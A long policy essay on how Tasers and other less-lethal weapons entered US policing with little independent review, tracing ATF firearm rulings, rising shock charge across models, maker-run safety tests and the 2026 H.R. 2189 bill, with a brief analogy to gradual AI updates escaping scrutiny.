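# How Less-Lethal Weapons Entered Policing with Little Review, and What That Suggests about AI

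## Less-lethal weapons and the kinds of review they could face

Less-lethal weapons are weapons that police and prison officers use to stop, move or subdue people at a lower risk of death than with a firearm. They include batons, pepper spray, beanbag rounds, stun grenades and the Taser, a handheld weapon that gives an electric shock. A typical definition comes from *Electronic Control Weapon Guidelines* (2011), which the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, drew up with the US Justice Department. It describes a less-lethal weapon as a tool for arresting or restraining people that is less likely than a conventional firearm to kill or seriously injure "when used as designed and intended". That condition is important because officers do not always use these weapons as intended.

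US police long had few options between a nightstick and a gun. In Time's *Police*, an early magazine report on the search for alternatives, the candidates were a net shot from a tube, water pistols loaded with vomit-inducing chemicals, and perhaps a tranquilliser dart. None could stop a person as fast as a bullet, and the sprays and nets lacked range, particularly in wind. *Nonlethal Weapons for Law Enforcement* (1972), a review of the field, defined such weapons as devices that should not, in normal police use, create "a substantial risk of permanent injury or death". It favoured using them to supplement firearms, not replace them. It also found that, apart from the nightstick and chemical agents, few had been tested or evaluated, or had reached officers.

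A Supreme Court ruling then gave police a stronger reason to want less-lethal weapons. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Court considered the death of an apparently unarmed 15-year-old whom police had shot as he fled a burglary. It ruled 6–3 that more than half the states had unconstitutionally permissive laws on deadly force. Officers who could no longer shoot a fleeing burglar needed another way to stop one. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, held conferences on less-lethal weapons, covering situations from domestic disturbances and barricaded suspects to hostage-taking and prison riots. Police leaders still wanted better tools in January 2019, when the Police Executive Research Forum and the Los Angeles police brought together about 225 people, including police chiefs and sheriffs, to look for some.

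These weapons were first called "non-lethal," which overstated their safety. A person whose muscles lock from an electric shock cannot break a fall, and the National Institute of Justice's *How Conducted Energy Devices Work* (2008) records head injuries and fractures from such falls, some of them fatal. By 1987, officials were using "less than lethal," as in Sweetman's *Report on the Attorney General's Conference on Less Than Lethal Weapons* (1987). The Police Executive Research Forum later insisted on "less-lethal" for electric weapons, arguing that they can kill even when the officer follows policy and training.

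The term "less-lethal" compares a weapon with some other kind of force, and that other kind can change. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice's *Less-Lethal Technologies* web page presented these tools as an alternative to lethal force. By 2012 the Institute had rewritten the page to present them as an alternative to other kinds of physical force that might be more dangerous. The change matters because a weapon that replaces a gunshot needs much less proof of safety than one that replaces a wrestling hold. The edit is not evidence, however, that officers had changed what they did.

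### How the devices work

The Taser is the main brand of conducted energy device, a weapon that uses an electric shock to incapacitate people or cause pain. Police documents also call these devices "electronic control weapons" and "conducted energy weapons". The Congressional Research Service's *Stun Guns, TASERs, and other Conducted Energy Devices* (2024) dates the first Taser to 1974. That model used gunpowder to fire its darts, while most later models use compressed nitrogen. When the officer pulls the trigger, the gas drives out two barbed darts, each connected to the weapon by a thin wire. If both lodge in skin or clothing, the body between them completes a circuit.

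The 50,000 volts that marketing and news reports tend to mention is a Taser's peak voltage when it sparks across open air. According to the National Institute of Justice's *How CEDs Work*, a body in the circuit receives about 5,000 volts. That is still far more than the 120 volts of an American wall socket, but the socket can easily kill because it supplies a high, continuous current, while a Taser supplies a low current in very short pulses. In the Institute's example, one pull of the trigger starts a five-second series of 19 pulses a second, each lasting 30 millionths of a second. Over those 95 pulses, current flows for a total of just under three thousandths of a second.

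The pulses stimulate the motor nerves, so the muscles between the darts contract and the person cannot make coordinated movements. The farther apart the darts land, the more muscle the current passes through. An officer can also press the front of the weapon directly against someone, which is called drive stun. The two contacts are then so close together that the shock causes local pain without locking the muscles. The Police Executive Research Forum found that many officers and managers wrongly thought drive stun was as effective as firing the darts, and warned that repeated pain may enrage a person instead of subduing them. Drive stun can lock the muscles if one dart has already lodged, because pressing the weapon against another part of the body completes the circuit. According to its maker, Axon, the recent TASER 10 fires its darts one at a time, whereas earlier models fired them in pairs.

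An acoustic hailing device is a loudspeaker that projects speech or a warning tone in a narrow, very loud beam. The main brand is the LRAD, short for Long Range Acoustic Device. An ordinary loudspeaker spreads sound widely because it is small compared with most of the sound waves it makes. A hailing device is larger and has many sound sources working in step across its face. Their waves arrive together straight ahead and add up, but they arrive out of step to the sides and partly cancel. The beam is narrowest at high pitches, where the waves are short (about 14 centimetres at 2,500 hertz), so a shrill tone spreads less than a deep voice. The beam can carry clear speech over a long distance, but close up it can cause pain or damage hearing. Whether it injures a listener depends on volume, distance and duration. Such devices were rare in policing at first. In a 2006 survey from the Center for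 American and International Law, 7.5% of departments authorised acoustic devices of any kind.

A police robot is usually a remote-controlled vehicle on wheels or tracks, with cameras, a radio or cable link and often a jointed arm. Bomb squads adopted them because the technician could stay well back from the explosive. The operator watches a screen and directs the movements, so most of these machines have had less independence than the word "robot" suggests. A police drone generally holds its own height and position, but a person still decides where it goes and why.

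### Four points at which review can happen

Review here means an examination of a tool's safety and proper use by someone who is not its seller or user and who has the power to stop or limit its use. This excludes a police association's advice and a department's inspection of its own conduct, however careful. Review also needs a trigger, which is a property of the product or an event that obliges someone to examine it. In the United States, this could happen at four points, with different people in charge of each.

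Congress and the federal agencies have most of the power to review less-lethal weapons before they are sold. Congress could require safety tests for police weapons, much as it requires makers of heart pacemakers to satisfy a regulator before selling them. The existing federal rules are firearms laws. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives treats a weapon as a firearm if an explosive drives its projectile, so most conducted energy devices fall outside those laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rest are subject to licensing rules and limits on who may own them, neither of which requires testing how a shock affects the body.

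A regulator needs an agreed way to measure a weapon's output before it can limit that output, but for electroshock weapons even the means of testing came late. *NIST Seeks Standardization for Electroshock Weapons* (Correctional News, 2009) reports that government scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had worked out ways to calibrate the instruments the industry used to measure high voltages and currents. By then, according to the industry, more than 11,500 agencies had about 260,000 of the weapons.

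The second point at which a weapon could be reviewed is purchase. The power to review purchases is divided among about 18,000 police agencies and the city councils, county boards and state governments that fund them, and federal grant-makers can attach conditions to their money. *Incapacitating Weapons*, a model policy for police departments from the Stanford Center for Racial Justice, reports that 40% of American agencies had Tasers in 2007 and 83%, or more than 15,000, had them in 2011. The 2011 figure may be a little high, since the manufacturer counted about 15,500 agencies across more than 40 countries in 2010. By 2020, 93.5% of agencies authorised officers to use conducted energy devices, according to a Justice Department survey analysed by the Congressional Research Service.

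Many buyers in those years knew little about the weapons. The National Institute of Justice's *Conducted Energy Devices* reports "considerable confusion" as the weapons spread, and little information on how they worked or how officers used them day to day. The Police Executive Research Forum issued nonbinding advice that departments should not rely solely on manufacturers when deciding whether to adopt the weapons, and should involve doctors, prosecutors and residents.

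The third point is rules on use, where American institutions have done most. The constitutional minimum comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in. Other officers handcuffed him, ignored his friend's explanation and threw him headfirst into a police car. His injuries included a broken foot. The lower courts had considered, among other things, whether the officers acted "maliciously and sadistically". The Supreme Court's opinion, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Graham v. Connor*, replaced that test with whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and whatever the officer's motives. The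 Court sent the case back without deciding whether the force used on Graham met the new test.

Judges applying the test consider factors such as the seriousness of the suspected crime, the threat the person posed, and whether the person resisted or fled. In Taser cases, federal appeal courts have also considered whether the officer gave a warning and how many shocks followed. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), an officer had shot a driver after a stop over unpaid tolls, and the lower courts had examined only the two seconds before the first shot. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the inquiry "has no time limit" and must include relevant earlier events.

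Under *Graham*, judges examine one officer's use of force on one occasion. A court may find a shock reasonable without considering whether the weapon was well tested or whether the newest model is stronger than the previous one. A person who sues may also face qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from many claims for damages.

State legislatures, city councils and police chiefs can set stricter rules than the Constitution does, and many have. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice found that in 2023, 48% of the 100 largest US cities had adopted some version of a rule that force must be necessary as well as reasonable. Only about 47% limited a Taser's use on one person to 15 seconds, even though the Forum had warned in 2011 that longer exposure might raise the risk of death.

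The last kind of review relies on records of harm. Medical examiners decide what to list as the cause of death, police departments log their use of force, and the Justice Department and the FBI could compile these records nationally. Individual departments may keep good records; one officer told researchers that "every cycle of the Taser is accounted for". But the Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive national duty to report uses of these weapons, and police participation in the FBI's use-of-force data collection is voluntary. Records can prevent harm only if someone with power over sales, purchases or rules acts on them.

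### Capability creep, function creep and incremental automation

Tools change after they pass or miss review. Capability creep occurs when a tool gains capabilities in steps that are each too small to trigger a new review. The Taser M26 is a small example. Early versions stopped the shock after five seconds. On later versions, and on the X26 that followed, the shock continues for as long as the officer holds the trigger. The early and later versions were both called the M26, and police executives at a 2010 meeting of the Police Executive Research Forum worried that some officers would not realise the difference.

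Function creep occurs when a tool stays the same but its use spreads beyond the one that justified it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. Koops defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The change looks like more of the same while it is happening, but it makes the system into something different, and people should have had the chance to argue about that. Koops had databases in mind, so the idea needs some stretching to cover a weapon or a vehicle, but it does fit the bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016.

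In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that such changes in use are normal. The paper gives the example of a system that controls who may enter a company's grounds and later tracks workers' attendance. Kornweitz argues that designers build such systems so that others can repurpose them, and that treating each new use as an aberration misunderstands the product. The same applies to hardware, since a robot's gripper can carry whatever fits in it. If Kornweitz is right, a reviewer who considers only the use named in the purchase request examines only a small part of what the product may be used for.

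Incremental automation is the step-by-step transfer of parts of a coercive act (finding, aiming, deciding, recording) from a person to a machine. The Taser's five-second cycle is a modest example. The officer decides to fire, but a circuit times the shock, and the officer has to switch the weapon off to shorten it. A weapon's capability can also grow while its automation decreases. When the M26 lost its automatic cut-off, it could shock for longer, and the officer regained some control over the timing.

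These ideas support an argument that coercive tools escape review through a series of small changes. A weapon enters service under a reassuring label, with little testing by outsiders. Its maker then improves it gradually, and police find new uses for it. The changes that trigger a new examination, such as a different propellant, a higher price or a new model name, have little to do with how much harm the tool can do, so no single step triggers one. Eventually police have a weapon that no outsider ever approved as a whole. AI systems that change through frequent small updates might escape scrutiny in the same way. The argument requires the small steps to be part of the cause, which is open to doubt. If nobody with the power to stop the first Taser examined it properly, review was missing from the first sale, and the later changes had none to escape.

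## Legal categories and the Taser's rising power

A federal safety agency examined the first Taser in 1976. For nearly three decades afterwards, no regulator examined the weapon again, while its makers changed its propellant, its shape and the strength of its shock. Federal officials focused instead on whether a Taser is a firearm, which depends mainly on what propels the darts. A maker can change the propellant separately from the amount of electricity sent down the wires, which largely determines the danger to the heart.

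### Gunpowder, rifling and gas

Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, any weapon that can "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive" is a firearm. The first Taser fired its barbs with four-fifths of a grain of smokeless powder, about 50 milligrams, but the federal firearms bureau (ATF) decided that it was not a firearm. Replying to an inquiry of October 1973, the bureau accepted that burning powder expelled the barbs but denied that the barbs were projectiles.

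The Consumer Product Safety Commission memo *Jurisdiction over the Taser Public Defender* records ATF's reasoning. Army research had found that an object must hit bare skin at 125 to 170 feet per second to break it, depending on the object's shape and material, and the Taser's barbs left the weapon well below that speed. The barbs also traveled only a short distance and stayed attached to the weapon by wires. ATF's reasoning did not address the electric shock, and its point about speed is odd for a weapon whose barbs must lodge in skin or clothing to work.

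The Commission, which deals with dangerous consumer goods, also wanted to know whether the Taser was a firearm, because Congress had excluded from its authority any article that would be subject to the federal excise tax on firearms and ammunition. The memo's author acknowledged that it was unclear which legal definition of a firearm applied to that tax. The author used the Gun Control Act's definition, considering it the fullest, and agreed with ATF that the Taser fell outside it. The Commission could therefore act, though the author warned that this view might change.

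The Commission did assess the weapon in 1976 and found that it should not kill a normal, healthy person, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Electrical Stun Devices* (McBride and Tedder, 2005), a report for the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. The finding did not cover people with heart disease or drugs in their blood, whom police often meet, or the stronger models that came later. McBride and Tedder call the assessment the only federal regulatory review of stun device safety up to 2005. Aegis Industries co-sponsored the conference behind their report and supplied the leader of its industry group. Those ties are a reason to be cautious about the report's favourable view of the devices, but they give little reason to doubt its account of who had regulated them.

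Also in 1976, ATF reversed its position. In Ruling 76-6, ATF (1976) held that the barbs and wires were projectiles even though they stayed attached to the weapon. It did not revisit the question of speed. Because an explosive expelled the barbs, the Taser was a firearm. It was also small enough to hide, which made it an "any other weapon" under the National Firearms Act, an older and stricter law. According to the Congressional Research Service, weapons in this catch-all category, which includes umbrella guns, must be registered and are subject to a $200 tax on making them and a $5 tax on transferring them. The ruling applied only to Tasers made from 1 May 1976, so identical ones made earlier had a different legal status.

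The ruling probably also removed the Taser from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority, because on the memo's reasoning a Taser that counted as a firearm fell under the excise tax and so outside that authority. The stricter label would then have replaced the only agency that had considered whether the shock could kill with one concerned with who made, sold and owned the weapon. This is an inference, because the tax law does not have to use the Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm.

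The weapon's shape changed next. Two later models, the TF76 and TF76A, had a grip set at an angle to the barrel and rifling, the spiral grooves inside a barrel that make a bullet spin. In Ruling 80-20, ATF (1980) decided that these models qualified for the National Firearms Act's exception for pistols with rifled barrels. They were therefore exempt from that law, though they remained firearms under the less strict Gun Control Act. ATF based its decision only on the grip and the rifling, so the strength of the shock made no difference.

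A change of propellant then took the Taser out of firearms law completely. Air Taser, the company that later became Taser International and then Axon, submitted a version to ATF that expelled its darts with compressed nitrogen. On 30 November 1993 ATF found that it was not a firearm. In June 1994 ATF told John Cover of Air Taser that the finding also covered the production version, which was slimmer and an inch longer than the prototype and used carbon dioxide instead of nitrogen. ATF reasoned that the device had no firearm frame, used no explosive to expel its darts, and had a bore under half an inch wide.

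Four years later the company asked whether the finding still held. ATF (1998) replied that a change of company name made no difference, as long as the current Air Taser had the same design, construction and method of operation as the one it had evaluated in 1993 and 1994. Taken literally, that condition is demanding, but the statutory definition doesn't mention electricity, so ATF had little legal reason to care whether a later model gave a stronger shock.

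The company's next weapon, the M26, appeared in 1999, after both letters had been written, so neither named it. It is unclear whether ATF ever classified the M26 separately, but the result would almost certainly have been the same, because it also used compressed gas to expel its darts. In 2005, McBride and Tedder wrote of the then-current Tasers that "although stun devices are guns, they are not firearms", and that ATF had therefore issued no restrictions or guidelines on their use.

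### Why no safety regulator stepped in

Once the Taser was no longer legally a firearm, the obstacle that had worried the Consumer Product Safety Commission was gone. The Commission has authority over the models Axon sells to the public. *Axon recently unveiled the TASER 10*, a blog post by the stun-gun seller Stunster, quotes Axon's annual report for 2022 acknowledging this. The Commission's authority over police models is less clear, because it covers only consumer products, and a weapon sold mainly to police departments is not obviously one.

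But that cannot be the whole explanation. McBride and Tedder cite company figures showing that by 2005 about 100,000 devices had been sold for private use and about 135,000 to law enforcement. A consumer market of that size gave the Commission grounds to take a second look at the technology. McBride and Tedder found that no federal agency had taken responsibility for the safety of stun devices, although the Justice Department had begun a study. There were no industry standards either.

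The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, is the other obvious candidate to review the Taser. It reviews pacemakers, and a Taser can also pace the heart, though unintentionally. The most likely reason the agency didn't review the Taser is that the weapon has no medical use and isn't sold as a treatment, but the agency's reasoning is poorly documented. McBride and Tedder borrowed its method, under which a product is safe if its risks are reasonable given the expected benefit and the available alternatives. They applied it using deaths that Amnesty International had compiled, animal studies and police departments' reports, but they had no power to require measurements from the manufacturer or keep a weapon off the market.

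### The charge goes up

A Taser's effect on the heart depends more on its delivered charge than on its voltage. Delivered charge is the amount of electricity in a single pulse, measured in microcoulombs. It equals current multiplied by time, so a designer can raise it with a stronger current or a longer pulse. Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, told a court in 2008 that charge was the key to cardiac risk. Zian Tseng, a heart-rhythm specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees, because a larger charge more easily makes heart muscle contract.

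In a 2017 Reuters investigation, Girion worked out the charge per pulse of successive Taser models from company specifications, court testimony, patents and scientific papers. The Air Taser of 1995 delivered 70 microcoulombs, too little to stop a determined person. The company found this out when a "pumped up" volunteer fought through the shock at a demonstration for police in Prague. Smith told the patent office that officers who relied on a weak stun gun could face "dire consequences". The M26 of 1999, which Taser designed to lock the muscles, delivered 85 microcoulombs. The X26 of 2003 delivered 100, partly because each pulse lasted longer.

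Each of those steps raised the published charge by about a fifth, and together they raised it by 43%. The company had a serious reason for the increases, because a Taser that fails may leave an officer with only a gun. The X26 was also lighter and smaller than the M26, which officers tended to leave in the car. The X26 sold very well, and in 2004, its first full year on the market, the company's revenue rose 177%.

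Taser also strengthened the X26 after it went on sale. The original version gave 19 pulses a second for two seconds and then 15 a second for the remaining three, a total of 83 pulses. The designers had reasoned that keeping a person down takes less electricity than knocking them down, and the slower rate saved the battery. Police complained that some people got up towards the end of the shock and broke the wires. Within the first year of sales, the company sent out new software with a new power pack, and the X26 then gave 19 pulses a second for as long as the officer squeezed the trigger.

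The update therefore raised the number of pulses in a five-second shock from 83 to 95, an increase of 14%. At the published 100 microcoulombs a pulse, the total charge rose from 8,300 to 9,500 microcoulombs. The weapon's name and propellant stayed the same. The update did not raise the charge of each pulse, the figure Smith and Tseng emphasise, so its effect on the heart is less certain than its effect on a person's ability to get up.

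In 2008 Taser learned from a study it had paid for that the X26 could deliver up to 135 microcoulombs per pulse when the darts were in flesh, about a third more than the early specifications had stated. The company corrected the specifications. The weapon had not changed, and police had been carrying it for more than four years, relying on the lower figure.

The 135 is not directly comparable with the 70, 85 and 100, because it is a maximum from a test in flesh and they are published specifications. The earlier models might also have exceeded their specifications in such a test. Steve Tuttle, the company's spokesman, objects to any comparison of charge across models, because the shape of the pulse differs and also affects safety. Tseng agrees that the shape matters but thinks that charge matters more. The figures still support the conclusion that output rose from the Air Taser to the X26,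 under a classification that did not depend on output.

### A captured heart, and a lower charge

In 2009, during a test of a prototype of Taser's next model, the X3, the weapon's pulses took over the heartbeat of a police volunteer, Subject No. 8. His heart raced at 240 beats a minute, four times its resting rate, for ten seconds. This effect, called cardiac capture, is not always dangerous, but it can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood.

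The researchers halted the test and told the company, which immediately lowered the charge. The X3 went on sale with a target charge of 63 microcoulombs. Taser declined to tell Reuters what the prototype's charge had been. A month after the test, Smith testified that the X3 was rated at 110 microcoulombs in the worst case, with the darts in the skin. He may have meant a stronger version than the one on sale, or the two figures may have been measured differently.

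Two weeks after the test, Smith told stock analysts that the X3's safety margin was "about double" that of the X26. In September 2009, two months after the episode, the company issued its first warning about risk to the heart and advised police to avoid shots to the chest. British government advisers later warned their own police that all Taser models might be as potent as the prototype. American police received no such official warning, because no agency was responsible for issuing one.

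Taser also considered reducing the maximum output of the X26s already in service. According to Magne Nerheim, its vice president for research, the engineers could not work out how to do it, and the company gave up. Tuttle said the X26 had too little space and memory for the circuit that meters the charge in the newer models. Taser kept selling the X26 alongside two new models with the 63-microcoulomb target, the X2 (2011) and the X26P (2013).

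In the summer of 2012 Nancy Schrock called 911 in Ontario, California, for help with her husband Tom, who was mentally ill and had heart problems. An officer fired a Taser X26 at him, hitting his abdomen with one dart, and then pressed the weapon against his chest. He collapsed, never regained consciousness and died a week later. The coroner said his heart had gone into fibrillation. Nancy Schrock sued, arguing that he might have lived if Taser had recalled or modified the X26. The court dismissed the case in 2017, before trial, and neither side would discuss the outcome.

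Taser stopped selling the X26 in the United States and Canada on 31 December 2014 but did not recall it. The company had sold more than 50,000 in the previous two years. It told police customers that the model was becoming obsolete, and covered the decision in a couple of sentences in its annual report. Many officers still carried X26s in 2017.

Tuttle said that Taser had never had reason to consider a recall, that the risk of every model was low and that the benefits outweighed it. Smith compared the X26 to a 1999 minivan, which does not become unsafe because the 2009 model has side airbags. The comparison is partly reasonable, but carmakers must meet federal safety standards and Taser did not have to. John Nockleby, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, told Reuters that an original design looks "a lot less safe" if a new one reduces harm and works nearly as well.

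Police have complained that the newer Tasers are less effective than the older ones, and a Houston officer sued the company over it. The company rejects the allegations. A higher charge stops more people but increases the risk to the heart. Taser chose 63 microcoulombs and told its instructors that this was "about the optimal level" for stopping people while maximising safety. No outsider with power over sales had checked that level or the earlier one of 100 microcoulombs.

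Small changes can also make a tool safer. The reduction in output from the X26 to the X3 was as easy to make as the earlier increases and, judging by the evidence about charge, made the weapon safer. A regulator that required a full examination before every change might have delayed it. But owners of existing X26s did not benefit, and a regulator with power over weapons already in use might have required changes to those weapons too.

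The latest models are harder to compare with earlier ones because public sources tend to compare them by voltage, which alone does not show how much charge a pulse carries. Stunster lists about 1,000 volts for the TASER 10 and 50,000 for the TASER 7, but this does not mean the newer weapon's shock is 50 times weaker.

### The TASER 10 becomes a firearm

The TASER 10, which Axon launched in January 2023, brought back explosive propulsion and with it the firearm classification. Six Republican members of Congress, all former police officers, described the mechanism in a letter in the Congressional Record (2026). The TASER 10's primer, a small explosive charge, expels the darts directly, which makes the weapon a firearm. Earlier gas-powered models also contain a primer, but they are not firearms because gas from a punctured cylinder expels the darts.

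The explosive is more powerful than compressed nitrogen, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so officers can fire from farther away. Stunster gives the range as 45 feet. The propellant test therefore detected a real increase in capability, but the legal consequences concern the people who make and hold the weapon. Axon needs a federal firearms licence to manufacture it, and ATF can inspect the company's compliance. Axon's *TASER 10 User Manual* warns that anyone who handles the weapon must be legally able to possess a firearm.

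The Congressional Research Service adds that the TASER 10 is not subject to the National Firearms Act, presumably because its bore is rifled. If so, the distinction ATF drew for the TF76 more than 40 years ago still determines which law applies.

| Change to the weapon | Federal legal test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Taser: powder expels barbs on wires | Is a barb on a wire a projectile? | ATF answered no after a 1973 inquiry, then yes in 1976 |
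| TF76 and TF76A: angled grip, rifled bore | Does the exception for rifled pistols apply? | Free of the National Firearms Act, still a firearm |
| Air Taser: compressed gas expels the darts | Does an explosive expel a projectile? | Not a firearm from 1993 |
| M26 and X26: published charge rises from 70 to 85, then to 100 microcoulombs | None on charge | No federal safety review |
| X26 update: 95 pulses in five seconds, up from 83 | None on pulse rate | Same model name, no federal safety review |
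| X3, X2 and X26P: target charge of 63 microcoulombs | None on charge | Taser made the cut itself and sold the X26 until the end of 2014 |
| TASER 10: an explosive expels the darts | Does an explosive expel a projectile? | A firearm again, but free of the National Firearms Act |

### The bill to change the test

H.R. 2189, the Law-Enforcement Innovate to De-Escalate Act, would take weapons like the TASER 10 out of the firearm category. It would create a class of "less-than-lethal projectile devices" and exempt them from the Gun Control Act, the National Firearms Act and the excise tax. To qualify, a device must not fire, or be readily convertible to fire, ordinary gun ammunition or any projectile faster than 500 feet per second. It must not take a magazine that loads through a pistol grip or one commonly used in semiautomatic guns. Its maker must have designed and intended it for use in a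 way "not likely to cause death or serious bodily injury".

The Attorney General would have 90 days after receiving a device to decide a classification request. The Treasury would publish a list of qualifying devices and update it every year. It would also list devices that meet every condition except the speed limit, and these would also be exempt from the tax and the National Firearms Act.

The bill would again make speed, which ATF had considered in 1973, part of the legal test. It sets no limit on charge and no method for measuring it. An official could perhaps consider charge when deciding whether a device is likely to kill, but the condition refers to the maker's design and intention, and the bill requires no medical test. A later model with twice the charge could also pass if its maker still intended it to be less lethal.

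The bill's supporters argue that the present test is an accident of drafting. Scott Fitzgerald, the Wisconsin Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that Congress had not meant to regulate Tasers in 1968. He said the firearm label also causes practical problems: prison officers in at least 12 states may not carry firearms on duty, many states restrict firearms in schools and hospitals, and police fear greater liability if they discharge a "firearm". For that reason, he said, departments in California, New York and Texas will not buy the newest Tasers. Supporters include the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, and the Coalition of Moms Against Police Brutality.

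Tribal police have perhaps the most concrete complaint. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, wrote that the ATF does not count tribes among the governments that may order firearms in bulk. A tribal department must therefore send someone to collect its weapons from a licensed dealer, as a private security company would, and some reservations have no dealer nearby.

Opponents answer that the bill does little for most police. Departments in all 50 states already use Tasers, background checks do not apply to their official purchases, and state and local agencies pay no excise tax on them. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, said that supporters had not produced a single case in which the firearm label had caused Taser use to be treated as deadly force. A joint letter from Brady, Everytown and other gun-safety groups added that nearly every state defines a firearm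 much as federal law does. Changing federal law may therefore not help a department that is worried about state law.

The main objection is that the bill applies to all buyers, not just police. Giffords' *Why We Care About the New Taser Bill in Congress* argues that it would open a new civilian market for Axon. The exempt weapons would not need serial numbers, and their buyers would not need background checks. The gun-safety groups expect people to convert some of these weapons into guns. They also fear that manufacturers would use explosive propellants to build smaller shock weapons for robots and drones.

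Some of these fears are exaggerated. Federal firearms law already doesn't cover gas-powered Tasers, and Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat who opposed the bill, pointed out that anyone can buy one online. The bill would exclude longer-range weapons too, which is a smaller change than giving felons access to Tasers for the first time. Fitzgerald also counted 34 states that bar violent felons and domestic abusers from possessing less-lethal devices. A device converted to fire bullets would presumably stop meeting the definition and become a firearm again, but it would be difficult to trace because it might have no serial number.

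Opponents have a stronger case about the bill's purpose. Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, proposed limiting the exemption to devices that state, local and tribal police use in their official capacity. That would have resolved the liability and tribal complaints without changing the rules for civilian sales. The House Rules Committee voted 8–3 against allowing the House to consider his proposal, according to its *H.R. 2189* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), which sets out the White House's case for the bill, openly favours easier access for "American citizens" as well as police. It also describes such devices as subject to the registration and tax rules for machine guns, which is wrong for the TASER 10 if the Congressional Research Service is right that the National Firearms Act does not cover it.

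On 10 February 2026 the House voted 214–217 against the rule for debating the bill, but that rule also covered other bills and would have blocked votes on tariffs until the end of July. A second rule without the tariff provision passed 216–215 the next day. The House passed the bill 233–185 on 12 February, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 2189 — Law-Enforcement Innovate to De-Escalate Act*. The Senate received it on 24 February, according to Legisletter's *Law-Enforcement Innovate to De-Escalate Act*, and in June it had gone no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it.

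ATF can also move a product out of the firearm category without a new law. In June 2026 it considered the BolaWrap 150, a hand-held device that shoots a Kevlar cord at 400 to 500 feet per second to tangle a person's arms or legs. This time ATF focused on a different word in the definition, "weapon", which the Supreme Court had recently defined as an instrument of combat. ATF's *BolaWrap 150 under the GCA and NFA* (2026) concludes that the device is not a weapon, and therefore not a firearm, because it restrains people without disabling them through pain or injury. A Taser would probably fail that test, because it locks the muscles and is very painful.

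The distinction between gas and explosives also leaves some lethal weapons outside the federal definition of a firearm, including air guns that can kill but use compressed gas to drive their pellets. Amendment's *Garrett's Law* summarises a bill, introduced in the House on 24 September 2026, that would extend the definition to some air guns based on the pellet's calibre, speed and capacity to cause death.

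## What the safety tests could and could not show

Police departments considering the M26 in 2000 could read a 44-page safety dossier from its maker, TASER International. The dossier, *Medical Safety Information* (2000), was confidential and meant only for law enforcement agencies. In the opening letter, Rick Smith wrote that the company had followed the drug industry's method of testing first on animals and then on people. But a drug company must then satisfy a regulator that can refuse to approve the product, while TASER gave its results directly to its customers.

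### The maker's evidence

The first experiment, in 1996, was a search for a stronger shock. Robert Stratbucker, a doctor who consulted for the company, shocked a sedated young pig weighing 18 kilograms, using four sizes of capacitor, the component that stores the energy for each pulse. At 0.44 joules a pulse, the Air Taser's level, the pig barely twitched. At 1.76 joules its muscles contracted completely, and the M26 uses a capacitor of that size. Sherry, Brown and colleagues (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Electrical Properties and Bio-Behavioral Effects*, a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, add that Stratbucker saw no extra heartbeats or damage to the heart. But the pig briefly stopped breathing during some shocks to the chest.

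The company then plotted the M26's output against two published limits for ventricular fibrillation, and the output fell well below both. These limits do not suit a Taser well. According to the notes under the chart, the standards define pulse length poorly, and one of the limits is the current that would cause fibrillation in half the population.

The main safety test involved five anaesthetised dogs weighing about 25 kilograms each. Stratbucker and Wayne McDaniel of the University of Missouri gave them 192 M26 discharges through external electrodes, and none caused fibrillation. To try to provoke it, they put electrodes where the heart was most exposed, gave the dogs adrenaline-like drugs, and gave one dog a toxic dose of ketamine, a chemical relative of the street drug PCP. In three dogs they pushed needles through the chest wall until the points touched the beating heart, then connected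 the M26 to the needles 13 times, still without causing fibrillation.

Stratbucker and McDaniel called their letter a preliminary report and inferred that the risk to a person was "very small". The results they listed, including 16 discharges from an Air Taser, account for only 221 of the 236 discharges they mentioned. They also did not report whether the shocks disturbed the heartbeat in ways short of fibrillation, such as cardiac capture. Sherry and colleagues pointed out this omission.

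The dossier ends with a registry of 915 "volunteers". Its summary lists a 99.78% rate of incapacitation and no injuries from the weapon itself, though one person bruised a shoulder in a fall. At some Canadian demonstrations, the testers offered a case of beer to anyone who could advance five feet during the shock, and nobody could. Most of the volunteers had the probes taped to them. A typical shock lasted a quarter or half a second, at most a tenth of the standard five-second cycle, and in many cases the current ran only from hip to calf or along one leg. The registry has columns for age, probe position and duration, but not for heart rhythm.

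Some of the later entries describe suspects, not volunteers. In Pueblo, Colorado, a man on cocaine and alcohol broke the wires and attacked the officers, who had to stun him several more times. In Columbus, Ohio, a woman reaching for a kitchen knife stayed on her feet through the first five-second shock. The summary lists only two people as less than fully incapacitated, and its descriptions of them don't match either of these cases. The police cases are useful in one respect, because they involve agitated people who survived full-length shocks. But the total combines them with half-second demonstrations, so it doesn't accurately describe either group.

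The National Institute of Justice paid for a separate test of effectiveness, which Sherry and colleagues ran in 2002 and 2003, when police had already been buying the M26 for about three years. They gave 11 minipigs 15 seconds of current from each of five devices, with at least 45 hours between shocks. The pigs had learned to press a panel for food, but after two shocks they would not go near it. Only the M26 made any pigs fall. Seven of the 11 fell, but two of them got up while the current was still on, and only three fell within the first five seconds.

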